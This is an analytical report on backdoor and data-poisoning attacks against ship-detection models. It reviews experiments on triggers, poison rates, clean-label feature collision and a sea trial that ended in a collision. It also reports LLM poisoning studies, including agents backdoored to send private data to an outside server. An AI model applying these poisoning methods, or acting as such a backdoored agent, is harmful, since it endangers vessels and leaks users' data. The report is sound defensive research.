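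Video makes the problem harder because honest mistakes also repeat when the same boat crosses many frames. SeaShips uses about one frame for every two seconds of video, so a boat that stays in view for little more than three minutes appears in 100 images. If the supplier photographed a single boat, the 100 poisoned images in the example, each missing the box around a boat with the same tarpaulin, could pass for one annotator's oversight. Varying the boats and backgrounds would make that explanation less plausible, so the attacker has to weigh the risk of detection against whatever variety the attack needs to work.

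Attacks that change a vessel's class can also go unnoticed because many people cannot tell vessel types apart. The annotators in Turku came from different backgrounds and understood the class names differently. Iancu and colleagues had to clarify the definitions and have people label the images again, with software tracking each object through the video to reveal inconsistencies. They had already based the classes on visible features instead of strict maritime terms. For example, a "passenger ship" usually has several noticeable side windows, and a "motorboat" looks sleek. The final dataset still has a "miscboat" class for vessels with none of these features, and it holds 11% of all labelled objects.

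Even experts cannot always identify the objects in maritime images, because distance and weather limit what anyone can see. In SMD-plus, Kim and colleagues reserved "other" for objects they could not identify, and these make up 14% of the total. *MASS-LSVD* also has a class for ships whose type its annotators could not determine.

Class names also differ between datasets. The collision regulations treat any vessel with an engine as a power-driven vessel, but BSH found datasets dividing these into "boat", "ferry", "vessel", "cruise", "speedboat", "warship" and several other classes. The agency recommends a common set of names, mainly so that crews under stress do not misread their displays. A common set would also help buyers, because without one a supplier can explain a wrong class as a difference in convention.

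Some dataset compilers take much more care. Experts checked each image in McShips at least five times, and MVDD13 includes a label only if three experts agree on the vessel's class. These checks make it harder for one dishonest annotator to change a class. They may not catch a missing box, since three experts can agree on the class of every ship they are asked about without anyone looking for ships that have no box. They also offer no protection if the supplier employs all the experts or edits the files afterwards.

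### Flags, hull markings and glare

Working boats carry flags, nets, fenders, fuel drums and painted numbers, and a reviewer has no list of what belongs on deck. A tarpaulin on a boat does not look out of place, unlike the yellow square on a stop sign in the experiment by Gu and colleagues. An attacker can therefore choose a trigger that reviewers would not question but that is rare enough for the attacker to control when it appears. This is an inference from what ships look like, and neither Iancu and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues tested whether reviewers can spot a planted object.

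Hull markings are especially hard to check because a detector is sometimes supposed to respond to them. The labelling guide for the Turku images lists the words "Coast guard" on the hull and a dark grey, black or brown colour as signs of a military or coast guard ship. A model that changes its answer when a certain word or stripe appears may therefore have learned what the developer wanted. Whether the response is a backdoor depends on who chose the marking and why, which a reviewer can't tell from the image.

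Many vessels are also tiny in the image. Most boxes in the Singapore dataset cover 4,000 pixels or less, about 63 by 63, in a frame of two million. A tarpaulin filling a tenth of such a box would measure about 20 pixels on each side, and a reviewer looking at the whole frame would probably not see its chequered pattern. The detector might have trouble with it too. In tests by Iancu and colleagues, the best detector overall had an average precision of 23% on small vessels and 47% on large ones. An attacker who wants the detector to pick up the trigger would do better to use boats closer to the camera, where a person can also see it.

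Glare and spray can also make wrong labels look right. MaSTr1478 includes 153 images of reflections, sun glitter and low light because such scenes often mislead detectors. MODS keeps some images with no obstacles, provided they show reflections or glitter. Developers need these pictures to teach a detector that a bright patch on the water is not a boat. But the pictures also make it seem correct to a reviewer when a bright, boat-sized shape has no box. Spray can make a wrong class look plausible by hiding the part of the hull that would have identified the ship.

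### Warships and merchant ships

Naval imagery is harder to check than pictures of merchant ships. Kim and colleagues note that security and proprietary rights often stop owners from releasing specialised datasets, and warships are an obvious case. SeaShips contains no warships, and the Split dataset excludes them. MVDD13 uses images from a camera on the project's own boat, but its images of military vessels come from ShipSpotting and MarineTraffic. A developer who needs images of warships without a navy as a partner is likely to depend on strangers' photographs.

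Buyers of merchant ship photographs can often check them against independent records, which few other buyers of specialised images can do. If a photograph shows a ship's name or number, a reviewer can look up its type, size and year of construction. Marvel already links most of its photographs to such details, so a bulk carrier labelled as a ferry would be easy to catch there. Many ships also broadcast their identity and position by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). If a supplier provides the time and place of each picture, a buyer can compare the pictures with those broadcasts.

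AIS is of little use for checking images that no longer have a recorded time and place, which include much of the web-gathered material. It also cannot show whether a tarpaulin was on deck. The Split dataset concentrates on small and medium-sized vessels because AIS and port traffic systems do not usually monitor them, and a small boat with a tarpaulin may well be one of these unmonitored vessels.

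## How does a supplier plant a backdoor, and how much data does it take?

The simplest way for a supplier to plant a backdoor is a dirty-label attack, in which he alters some images and gives them wrong labels or bounding boxes. The tarpaulin attack and the stop-sign experiment in *BadNets* are both examples.

### False boxes and missing boxes

In 2022 Chan and colleagues tested four aims an attacker might have against a detector. They digitally blended a small chessboard pattern into the training images as the trigger, and their target class was "person".

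To make the detector report an object that wasn't there, the researchers put the pattern at a random spot in the image and added a "person" box around it. To make it misclassify one object, they put the pattern in a corner of the object's box and changed its class to "person". To make it misclassify everything in view, they put a single pattern in the corner of the image and changed every object's class. To make it miss people, they put the pattern on each person and deleted the box. On a ship, the same attacks could make the software report a vessel on empty water, report a ferry as a buoy, report everything in a harbour as buoys, or miss a boat.

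The researchers trained two detectors on images from Pascal VOC and COCO, two public collections of everyday photographs. One was Faster R-CNN, the design from the traffic-sign experiment. The other was YOLOv3, which predicts boxes and classes in a single pass, without first proposing regions.

| Aim | Poison rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Invent an object | 10% | 95–98% |
| Misname one object | 30% | 59–88% |
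| Misname every object | 30% | 47–76% |
| Make objects vanish | 20% | 55–80% |

Making the detector report an object that wasn't there was easiest, because the detector only has to memorise the pattern, whatever else is in the picture. Making it miss a person is harder, because the pattern has to outweigh all the other evidence that a person is there. The pattern hid fewer than 5% of people from detectors trained on clean data, so the backdoor did not work simply by covering people up.

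These poison rates are too high for the supplier in the ship example. To poison 20% of the company's 100,000 training images, he would have to alter every image he sold, and 30% would be more than he sold. Chan and colleagues ran one vanishing attack that altered only 1% of the images. Its target class was sheep, and 37% of the sheep with the pattern vanished, compared with about 5% for a clean detector. They attributed the weaker result to the small number of sheep in the data.

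Luo and colleagues used a poison rate of 5%. They pasted a white patch onto randomly chosen objects of any class, covering 1% of each object's bounding box, and set the box's width and height to zero. On test images with the patch, the poisoned Faster R-CNN scored 10.6% mAP, while a detector trained on clean data scored 35.2%. On images without the patch, the two detectors scored within a point of each other. Two newer detectors gave similar results.

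Five per cent would still be 5,000 images for the ship company, a quarter of what it bought. But neither team tried to find the smallest amount of poisoned data that works, so an attacker might succeed with less.

### Ordinary objects as triggers

Both teams added their triggers to the training images digitally. In *Dangerous Cloak*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2022) used a real object, a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear, bought online for about $3.50. They filmed three volunteers indoors and outdoors, split the videos into still images, and drew a box around everyone except the person in the blue shirt. Volunteers wearing the same shirt in black or yellow did get boxes, so the detector had to learn that the combination of blue and the bear meant no box.

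The researchers mixed 502 of these images with about 14,000 from Pascal VOC. In test videos of people who appeared in none of the poisoned images, YOLOv3 missed the wearer of the blue shirt in 86% of frames on average. Adding 50 more poisoned images, taken in poor light or from further away, raised this to 98%.

The detector learned a narrow exception. It still marked people who wore the shirt in red or grey, colours that were not in its training data. This helps the attacker, because testers would be more likely to notice a detector that missed everyone in a bear T-shirt. A supplier could get a similarly narrow exception by including boats with plain orange tarpaulins and drawing their boxes correctly.

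Chan and colleagues also tried pictures of a watermelon, the sun and a Poké Ball as triggers, and got almost the same results as with the chessboard. Luo and colleagues found little difference between four patterns. So the attacker can choose the trigger fairly freely, at least among patterns the detector can make out.

The T-shirt attack mostly failed on Faster R-CNN, which missed the wearer in only 14% of frames on average. Ma and colleagues attribute this to how Faster R-CNN learns what background looks like: it uses a random sample of image regions, which seldom includes the person without a box. They raised the rate to 94% by changing the training procedure, which a supplier of images cannot do.

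Their conclusion that poisoned data alone cannot put a vanishing backdoor into a detector of this type is too strong, because Chan and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both did it. These two groups used poison rates of 20% and 5%, compared with about 3% for the T-shirt, and their triggers were pasted patterns that looked much the same every time. Either difference could explain the disagreement. The buyer's choice of detector may well affect how much poison the supplier needs, but the supplier may not know which detector the buyer will use.

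### Attacks that alter only the annotations

The poisoned images in the T-shirt experiment were unedited photographs, and only their annotations were false. Ma and colleagues staged the scenes, but training works the same way if the shirt is in the photograph by chance.

A dishonest annotator could therefore plant a backdoor in the company's own 80,000 photographs without changing a pixel, for instance by leaving out the boxes around boats that carry a white liferaft canister with a red stripe, or by labeling those boats with the wrong class.

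An annotator who only draws the boxes has less control than a supplier who provides both the pictures and the boxes. The canister he uses as a trigger has to appear often enough in his batches, but it must be rare enough that the detector doesn't start missing boats in ordinary tests. Other annotators will also get pictures of boats with the same canister and box them correctly. Each correct box raises the training loss when the detector misses a boat with the canister, so honest annotators could cancel out the effect of one who handles only a small part of the work.

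It is hard to say how many correct boxes that would take. The T-shirt experiment doesn't help, because no one wearing the blue shirt in the poisoned images had a box. A supplier of annotated images can do the same by ensuring that every chequered tarpaulin in the delivery is on a boat without a box.

### How a correct label can mislead

Careful annotation by the buyer would defeat all of these attacks. A supplier who expects the ship company to redraw his bounding boxes needs a clean-label attack, which works even when the annotations are correct. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) notes that whether an attack uses false or correct labels strongly affects which defences can work.

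Clean-label attacks exploit the way a neural network represents images. The early layers of a classifier turn a picture into a list of numbers, called its features. The last layer divides the space of possible features into regions, one for each class. Two pictures that look different to a person can have almost the same features.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, built an attack on this, which they called a feature collision. The attacker searches for an image $x$ that minimises

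$$\|f(x) - f(t)\|^2 + b\,\|x - c\|^2$$

Here $t$ is the target, the picture that the attacker wants the finished model to get wrong. The base image $c$ is an honest picture from the class that he wants the model to give instead. The function $f$ is the part of the network that turns a picture into features. The double bars and the square stand for squared distance: subtract one list of numbers from the other, square each difference and add up the results. (Shafahi and colleagues write $\beta$ for the weight $b$ and $b$ for the base image $c$.)

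The first term is small when $x$ has nearly the same features as the target. The second is small when $x$ has nearly the same pixels as the base image, so a person would mistake one for the other. A larger weight $b$ keeps $x$ closer to the base image.

Suppose the target is a photograph of a patrol boat and the base image shows a fishing boat. The crafted picture looks like the fishing boat, so any honest annotator will label it "fishing boat", but its features lie among those of patrol boats. To classify it correctly, the model has to shift the boundary between the two classes so that the picture falls on the fishing-boat side. The target has almost the same features, so the model classifies it as a fishing boat too. Nothing in training prevents this, because the target is not in the training data.

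Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a classifier that separated dogs from fish. They took a network that someone else had trained and retrained only its last layer, using 1,800 clean pictures and one crafted picture. The attack worked in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target, and accuracy on other pictures fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points. The researchers acknowledge that the setting was unusually favourable to the attacker. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights, enough to fit all 1,801 pictures exactly.

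A single crafted picture did not work when all the layers were retrained, this time in a smaller network. The early layers changed so that the picture's features moved back among those of its own class, while the target's features stayed where they were. The attack needed about 50 crafted pictures, each made from a different base image with a faint overlay of the target. It then succeeded about 60% of the time when the aim was to make the model mistake a bird for a dog.

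Fifty pictures would fit within the supplier's 100, but the attack would be of little use to him. It controls the answer for one particular picture, and a camera on a moving ship never records the same picture twice. This is targeted poisoning, and it has no trigger that he could reuse on another vessel.

The attacker must also know the network and its weights, though not the rest of the training data. An attacker could plausibly know both when a developer starts from a public model, as the Plymouth team did with YOLOv8. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes feature collision as reliable when the attacker knows the model, but describes a different network as a problem for the attacker because it computes different features.

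Other researchers have combined correct labels with a trigger. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) credits Turner and colleagues with the first such backdoor, in 2019. Their attacker alters only pictures of the class he wants the model to output. He adds the trigger and makes small changes that make the real object harder for the network to recognise, so the trigger becomes the easier clue to the label. According to the 2024 paper, clean-label backdoors generally need a higher poison rate than dirty-label ones and still succeed less often.

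A detector's annotations include boxes as well as classes, so a clean-label attack must leave both correct. Ma and colleagues suggested in 2022 that such an attack might be possible. *Attacking by Aligning* (2023) then described attacks that make objects vanish or appear without any change to the annotation files. Under its definition, the number of objects visible in each image must match the number in the annotation, so the attacker cannot paste in an extra boat and leave it without a box. The attacker knows nothing about how the buyer will train the detector.

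*Mirage* (2026) takes the same approach to detectors that use LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. According to the paper, this kind of poisoned data passes checks for consistent labels, but clean-label attacks on detectors are harder to carry out than dirty-label ones. So if the ship company redraws every box itself, the supplier could still plant a backdoor, but the attack would take more skill and probably more images.

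The trigger in the training data can also differ from the one in front of the camera. In *Twin Trigger Generative Networks for Backdoor Attacks against Object Detection*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) used one network to spread a pattern too faint for a person to notice across the whole training image. A second network designed a visible patch that sets off the same behaviour in the finished detector. They report drops in mAP of 70.0% and 84.5% in tests with YOLOv5 and YOLOv7.

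If this worked at sea, a reviewer who knew exactly which patch the attacker would use would still not find it in any training image. However, the attacker in this experiment can send test images to the finished detector, which a data supplier usually cannot do. He also has to use the patch that the second network generates rather than a tarpaulin of his choice.

### Count or share

The supplier's 100 poisoned images are 0.5% of what he sold but only 0.1% of what the company trains on, because the company added 80,000 photographs of its own. Those photographs reduce the risk of a backdoor only if it depends on the share of poisoned images rather than their number.

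Ma and colleagues used about 500 poisoned images, roughly 3% of their training set. To repeat their attack on a training set of 100,000 images, a supplier would need about 500 poisoned images if success depends on the number of them, or about 3,000 if it depends on their share of the set.

The way training works gives some reason to expect the number of poisoned images to matter. In each pass over the data, the detector is trained on all 100 of them, however many other images there are. The clean images train it to mark boats, but they don't directly contradict the exception unless they show a chequered tarpaulin. But every clean image also adjusts the weights, so the detector may lose some of what it has learned about the trigger if more of them come between one poisoned image and the next.

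The most direct test of this question used language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of four sizes from scratch. The models ranged from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Larger models normally get more training text, so the researchers gave the largest more than 20 times as much as the smallest.

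Researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text of language models of different sizes. Each document contained a passage of ordinary writing, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to train the model to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. With 250 documents, the attack worked on every size of model, but with 100 it did not. The 250 documents worked about equally well on the smallest and largest models, although they made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the largest model's.

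In this comparison, the larger models were trained on more text. Larger models can learn from fewer examples, which might have offset the dilution of the poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues partly addressed this by training the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and the results were again similar for the same number of poisoned documents.

Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to the ship company's situation. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, which developers sometimes get from outside contractors. In these experiments, the backdoor made the model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. When the researchers kept the model the same and raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

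In a separate experiment, the model needed more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same batch, the group of examples processed before each adjustment to the model's weights. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the backdoor. They tested simple behaviours, such as producing gibberish or switching from English to German, and did not establish whether more complicated ones need more data.

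Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, found a sharp threshold. They worked with AI agents, language models that carry out tasks by using software tools or websites. In one of their scenarios the attacker poses as a data provider, much like the supplier of ship images, and the backdoor makes the agent send private information to an outside server. They added different numbers of poisoned examples to 4,000 clean ones from a simulated retail service:

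| Poisoned examples | Relative to the clean examples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1% | 0% |
| 80 | 2% | 1.02% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 97.13% |

With twenty more poisoned examples, an attack that had almost never worked succeeded almost every time. Removing some of the poisoned examples might therefore stop the attack completely or have no effect, depending on how close the attacker is to the threshold. An attacker who doesn't know the threshold has a reason to supply more poisoned examples than he needs.

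The experiment does not show whether the count or the share of poisoned examples matters, because the number of clean examples stayed at 4,000 and both rose together. Boisvert and colleagues also ran the attack on web-browsing agents with about 45,000 clean examples, where it began to work at 225 poisoned examples, or 0.5%. That threshold was higher than the retail task's as a count but lower as a share. The tasks and triggers also differed, so this does not refute Souly and colleagues, but it does mean that their figure of 250 is not universal.

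The backdoor's success depended heavily on the trigger. At a 5% poisoning rate, a trigger written in natural language worked 98.2% of the time, while a string of random codes of the same length worked 8.4% of the time. Backdoors also worked more often in larger models. With 200 poisoned retail examples, the success rate was 47% in a model with 3 billion parameters and over 99% in models with 7 billion or more.

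None of this establishes how many poisoned images it takes to backdoor a detector. The Souly and Boisvert studies tested only language models. The Chan and Luo studies varied the poison rate for detectors and found that more poison made the attacks more effective. But they used datasets of a fixed size, so the number and share of poisoned images rose together, as in the retail experiment, and we can't tell from their results which one determines whether an attack works.

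Evidence from image classifiers suggests that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the training data. The face-recognition attack by Chen and colleagues used about 50 poisoned samples, which were such a small share of the training data that dilution can't have offered much protection. That result does not carry over directly to a detector, though.

The language-model numbers are also a poor guide because the training differs. Souly and colleagues went through their fine-tuning data once, while Ma and colleagues went through theirs 100 times, using each poisoned photograph on every pass. A hundred images could have as much effect as thousands used once, or less, since repeated pictures of the same boats add little variety.

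It is therefore uncertain whether the tarpaulin attack would work with 100 images, which is twice what Chen and colleagues needed for a classifier and a fifth of what Ma and colleagues used on a detector. The company would still be unwise to rely on dilution. If it wrongly assumes that the poisoned share of the data matters, it may relax its checks because the supplier's part looks small.

### What weakens a backdoor

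Developers usually alter a training image at random each time they use it, by flipping, cropping, resizing or recolouring it, or by combining it with other images. This is called augmentation, and it gets more variety out of a limited number of pictures.

Augmentation could help or hurt the attacker, depending on the method. A chequered tarpaulin is still chequered after a flip, and Chan and colleagues planted their backdoors with random flips switched on. Cropping might cut the tarpaulin out of some copies and leave an ordinary boat without a box, which would weaken the link the detector learns between the tarpaulin and the missing box. Colour changes might also weaken a trigger that depends on being orange. But if the trigger survives these changes, the detector learns it in many sizes, positions and shades, and the backdoor may become more reliable. The 50 extra T-shirt images in poor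 light or from a distance did make the backdoor more reliable, although Ma and colleagues photographed these rather than generating them with software.

These expectations are based on how the methods work, and Chan and colleagues used only flips as augmentation. The faint pixel changes in clean-label attacks are probably easier to disrupt than a tarpaulin trigger, since resizing an image alters every pixel.

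One common training method could increase the number of poisoned images. Kim and colleagues improved their ship detector by automatically copying rare vessels from some images into others. The software needs a box to know what to copy, so it would skip a boat whose box the supplier had left out. But if the supplier had labelled the boat as a kayak, and kayaks were rare, the software might paste it into hundreds of other scenes, along with the tarpaulin on its deck and the false label. The detector would then train on many more poisoned images than the 100 the supplier planted.

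Many developers train a model in stages, first on a large general dataset and then on a smaller one of their own. If the first dataset is poisoned, the second stage is further training on clean data. Chan and colleagues tested this case by training detectors on poisoned COCO images and then fine-tuning them on clean images from Pascal VOC. The table gives the attack success rate for Faster R-CNN first and YOLOv3 second.

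| Aim | Before clean fine-tuning | After clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Invent an object | 95%, 96% | 94%, 92% |
| Misname one object | 63%, 59% | 18%, 18% |
| Misname every object | 47%, 49% | 14%, 15% |
| Make objects vanish | 80%, 57% | 63%, 51% |

Chan and colleagues state in their abstract that fine-tuning cannot remove the backdoor. This fits their results for the attacks that make objects appear or vanish, but the attack that makes the model mislabel objects lost most of its effect. They think this is because Pascal VOC and COCO define some classes differently. For example, the "tv" class in Pascal VOC includes computer monitors and laptops, whereas COCO has a separate class for laptops. After fine-tuning, the trigger made the model label only 5% of televisions as people, compared with 38% of cars.

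If that explanation is right, the change of definitions caused much of the backdoor's weakening, and fine-tuning on data with the same definitions might have left more of it in place. Class names vary more between maritime datasets than between most others. A company that replaces a supplier's classes with its own could therefore accidentally weaken a backdoor that makes the detector misname a boat, but it should not expect the same effect on one that makes the detector ignore a boat.

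Other vanishing attacks on detectors also survived further training. Ma and colleagues took a CenterNet detector with the T-shirt backdoor and trained it to recognise elephants and stop signs as well. The attack's average success rate fell from 99% to 79%. It stayed at 100% in some videos and dropped from 97% to 53% in one. They expected longer training to reduce the rate further. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned Faster R-CNN on clean images, and it still missed most objects with the white patch.

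Backdoors can survive further training because images without the trigger don't directly penalize them. If a detector has learned to ignore boats with chequered tarpaulins, that behaviour adds nothing to the loss on a picture with no such boat. The backdoor fades only if the weights that produce it change while the detector learns something else.

Further training on clean data weakens some backdoors in language models but leaves others largely intact. Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor for switching languages slowly weakened over at least 1,700 further training steps on clean text. The speed depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data, but they had too few cases to say why. Boisvert and colleagues started with agents trained on data that was 25% or 50% poisoned, and the attack still worked more than 90% of the time after further training on thousands of clean examples.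 In another test, they trained an agent by rewarding it for completing tasks in which the trigger never appeared. Its success rate on the tasks rose by about ten percentage points, and the backdoor still worked in over 99% of cases.

The ship company could train on the 20,000 bought images first and finish with its own 80,000, instead of mixing them. Judging by the detector results, this would probably weaken a tarpaulin backdoor but not remove it. The backdoor would weaken more if some of the company's own photographs showed boats with chequered tarpaulins and correct boxes, but the company would have to know the trigger to include them deliberately.

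## Do these attacks work on real ships and vehicles?

Researchers tested most of the attacks described so far on public photo collections or on short videos filmed on land. A few groups have tested poisoning attacks on ship detectors, and one ran a poisoned detector on a boat at sea.

### Pirates who pass for a ferry

*Vulnerability of Clean-Label Poisoning Attack for Object Detection* (Lee and Lee, 2023) describes a hypothetical attack in which pirates make a ship's collision-avoidance system mistake their boat for a ferry. The pirates film a ferry approaching the kind of ship they want to rob, make a poisoned image for each frame of the video, and publish the images as a new, trustworthy dataset. A developer trains the system on them, gets high accuracy and notices nothing wrong. The system works normally on board until the pirates approach in a boat, somewhere that looks like the place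 they filmed. It then reports a ferry, leaving the ship open to attack.

The poisoned pictures come from the feature-collision method of Shafahi and colleagues. To make their boat pass for a ferry, the pirates would need pictures that look like ferries but have almost the same features as the boat. The scenario reverses this by having the pirates film a ferry and build the poison on pictures of a boat, which should make the detector mistake the ferry for a boat. Lee and Lee state in their abstract that the trained model mistook boats for ferries, so the error is probably in the written steps, not in the experiment.

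They used SMD-plus, the corrected version of the Singapore Maritime Dataset, and trained YOLOv5, a fast public detector, on clean and poisoned pictures together. On ordinary test images it scored an mAP of 0.858 over all classes, with 0.937 for boats and 0.855 for ferries. They also ran it on frames from two videos:

| Video | Frames | Frames with no detection | Frames with the wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
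| MVI_1470 | 168 | 0 | 168 |
| MVI_1469 | 528 | 2 | 0 |

The results table does not give the role of either video. MVI_1470 is presumably the target scene, which the poison was meant to affect. MVI_1469 could be a control or the source of the ferry pictures. The detector handled MVI_1469 normally apart from two missed frames.

The 168 errors are closer to one success than to 168 separate ones, because 168 consecutive frames last only about six seconds at 25 or 30 frames per second, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. In the scenario, the pirates make one poisoned picture per frame. If the experiment did the same, the detector was tested on the same frames used to build the poison. Real pirates would come back on another day, with different light and waves and a slightly different approach. The results include no second film of the same boat, so they do not show whether the attack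 would work under those conditions.

This attack is targeted poisoning of a scene known in advance, not a backdoor, so the pirates must choose the boat and the approach before the developer trains the model.

The detector also drew a box around the boat in all 168 frames, but labeled it a ferry. Software that only has to avoid collisions would still have kept clear of it. A crew watching for pirates might relax when the screen shows a ferry, so the error matters more to them.

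None of the tables gives results for a detector trained without the poison. A single run with such a detector would have shown whether the poison caused the errors. Kim and colleagues had to reclassify many wrongly labelled ferries when they corrected the dataset, so a clean detector might also have confused this boat with a ferry. The model's good scores on other boats make that an unlikely explanation for 168 errors out of 168.

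Lee and Lee did not test whether a developer would accept the pirates' dataset, the part of the scenario that concerns a buyer most. They trained the detector on their own poisoned pictures, and they call the scenario hypothetical and the experimental conditions limited. A companion paper, *Evaluating the Vulnerability of YOLOv5 to Adversarial Attacks* (2023), explicitly assumes acceptance as a premise of its experiment. In its scenario, the attacker exploits the shortage of maritime images by distributing pictures with slight added noise. The developer checks the pictures, mistakes the noise for ordinary camera noise and accepts them.

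The companion experiment was instead meant to lower the detector's overall accuracy. It used 120 sets of altered pictures, made with six neural networks, four methods and a range of strengths. The stronger alterations were visible, but the paper argues that a person would struggle to tell them from optical noise. That is plausible for one grainy picture taken at dusk, but a reviewer might be more suspicious of a whole delivery with the same grain, including pictures taken in bright sunlight.

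### A second study of ship detectors

*Adversarial Attack on Autonomous Ships Navigation Using K-Means Clustering and CAM* (Ingle, Patil and Pawale, 2025) also combines the Singapore data, YOLOv5 and feature collision, and adds a way to choose which parts of a picture to alter.

They use two standard tools for this. Class activation mapping produces a heatmap of the regions that counted most towards a network's choice of class. K-means clustering sorts data points into groups by assigning each point to the nearest group centre, moving each centre to the average of its points, and repeating until little changes. Both tools also appear in work on finding poison, but here they serve the attacker. The alteration has the form

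$$x' = x + e\,M$$

where $x$ is the original picture, $M$ is the heatmap and $e$ is a small number that sets the strength. The changes therefore fall mostly on the regions that the network relies on, and the rest of the picture stays almost as it was.

The detector's accuracy on rafts fell from 0.886 to 0.643 after it was trained on the poisoned data. Its accuracy on kayaks fell by about one point, and its accuracy on ferries hardly changed. Ingle and colleagues report that the detector mistook 36.1% of rafts for boats. If accuracy means the share of rafts it got right, that figure is slightly too high, because an accuracy of 0.643 means it got only 35.7% wrong in total.

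The paper has other problems of this kind. It describes the attack as making boats look like ferries in one place and like "plaques" in another, but the results are about rafts that look like boats, and "raft" is not one of the seven classes it lists for the dataset. A column that must be recall is headed "reminisce". The hardware description mentions an attack on graph neural networks, a type of model not otherwise used in the experiment.

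Its scores on ordinary test images are also very close to those that Lee and Lee published two years earlier:

| Class | mAP, Lee and Lee | mAP, Ingle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.858 | 0.857 |
| Boat | 0.937 | 0.937 |
| Vessel/ship | 0.960 | 0.958 |
| Ferry | 0.855 | 0.840 |
| Kayak | 0.590 | 0.596 |
| Buoy | 0.895 | 0.889 |
| Sailboat | 0.995 | 0.994 |
| Other | 0.772 | 0.766 |

Two teams that train the same detector on the same pictures should get similar scores, so the match doesn't necessarily mean anything. But it is hard to count the study as independent confirmation, and the unexplained rafts make its main result hard to interpret.

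Ingle and colleagues' own results for their new method are mixed. They compared it with the fast gradient sign method, a well-known technique that nudges every pixel in the direction that increases the model's loss. At the weakest setting, the new method reduced accuracy to 83%, compared with 87% for the older one. At the strongest, it reduced accuracy to 61%, compared with 13%. An attacker who wants to stay hidden cares more about the weak setting, where the gap is small. All the tests used images from the dataset, so they don't show how well the attack would work at sea.

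### The Plymouth sea trial

Walter and colleagues took a poisoned detector to sea. They were evaluating Bauza, an uncrewed Royal Navy boat with probes that measure underwater sound, temperature and pressure for anti-submarine work. An operator ashore controls the boat through a satellite link. If the link fails, the camera software takes control. The boat then continues its mission unless the front camera shows any object, in which case it stops and waits for the operator.

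A large, heavy boat with a poisoned model would have been dangerous in a busy port, so the team ran the riskier tests with the same model on a much smaller boat, Yellow Tin, and controlled the throttle manually throughout.

The team poisoned stored training files, so the trial does not show that a vendor could have delivered the poisoned data. They added a coloured pattern to training pictures, varying its size, position and orientation, and relabelled the vessels in them from "vessel" to "trigger". They altered the validation and test data in the same way, which let the model pass its checks. On the water, the boat behaved normally until a multicoloured flag came into the camera's view. The model then misclassified the vessel with the flag, the software did not react, and the boat hit the vessel.

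Walter and colleagues do not say which of the two boats crashed, but it was probably Yellow Tin, which they used for the dangerous tests. The model failed to recognise the obstacle, but if the boat was Yellow Tin, a person was also controlling the speed and chose to keep it moving. In that case, the collision shows what the software would have allowed, but it is weaker evidence of what an unattended boat would have done.

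They tried several patches in different conditions:

| Condition | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Size, from an A4 sheet to 2 by 1 metres | The detector picked up larger patches from further away |
| Colour, from rainbow to marine camouflage | Bright patches worked over greater distances |
| Sunlight | The attack was steadier with the light behind the boat's direction of travel |
| Salt and water droplets on the camera housing | Both normal classification and the attack got worse |

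The paper gives no attack success rate, poison rate, distance, boat speed or number of runs for these effects. Its only description of range is that the attack worked "even from a significant distance". Readers therefore cannot tell whether the attack usually worked or whether the team photographed its best run. Walter and colleagues considered a measured comparison outside the scope of their work and suggested it for future research.

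Geometry gives some idea of why size mattered. Suppose a camera records images 1,920 pixels wide and covers an angle of 60 degrees. At 100 metres, a patch 2 metres wide takes up about 33 pixels across, while the long side of an A4 sheet takes up five. At 500 metres the large patch is down to seven pixels, too few for the detector to make out much of a pattern. (These figures are an illustration and do not describe Bauza's camera.)

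Bright patches work over longer distances than camouflage patterns, but a reviewer is more likely to notice them. An orange-and-white tarpaulin might avoid this trade-off, because bright safety colours are normal on a boat. The trial did not test an everyday object like this.

A data supplier could not copy the Plymouth method directly, because the buyer would see an extra class called "trigger" in the dataset's list of classes. Labelling the vessel as another real class would not have worked against Bauza either, because its software stops for any object. Walter and colleagues suggest that giving a vessel the wrong class could become dangerous in a later version that stops for ships but ignores sea birds. To defeat the present rule, the supplier would have to leave the vessel's box out of the training labels so that the model learns not to detect it.

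The same team also tested a way to hide a vessel without poisoning any data. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern designed to confuse a detector trained on clean data. Walter and colleagues made one by trial and error in software, without using the model's internal workings. With the patch on the wheelhouse, the detector no longer found the vessel. They consider this one of the most likely attacks on the boat because the attacker doesn't need access to the training data. However, they added the patch to the image digitally, whereas the backdoor responded to a real flag. The detection was also weak without the patch, with a confidence of 0.57 in rain and poor light. An attacker who can make such a patch work outdoors has less reason to become a data supplier.

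### Triggers outside the laboratory

Attacks often work less well on images from real cameras than on test images. The Plymouth team tried to fool the detector by changing one pixel, a method other researchers had used successfully on small, low-resolution pictures. It worked less well on the boat's sharper images, and changing 50 pixels had only limited success.

Backdoors in object detectors can also fail when the trigger is a real object. Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (*On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors in the Physical World*, 2024) tested traffic-sign and vehicle detectors on video from moving cars and drones, using real objects as triggers. The usual way to poison the data, digitally pasting a trigger into training images, works well against classifiers but did not produce effective attacks in these videos. They then developed Morphing, a method that tailors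 the poisoned images to object detection, and backdoors planted with it did respond to the physical objects.

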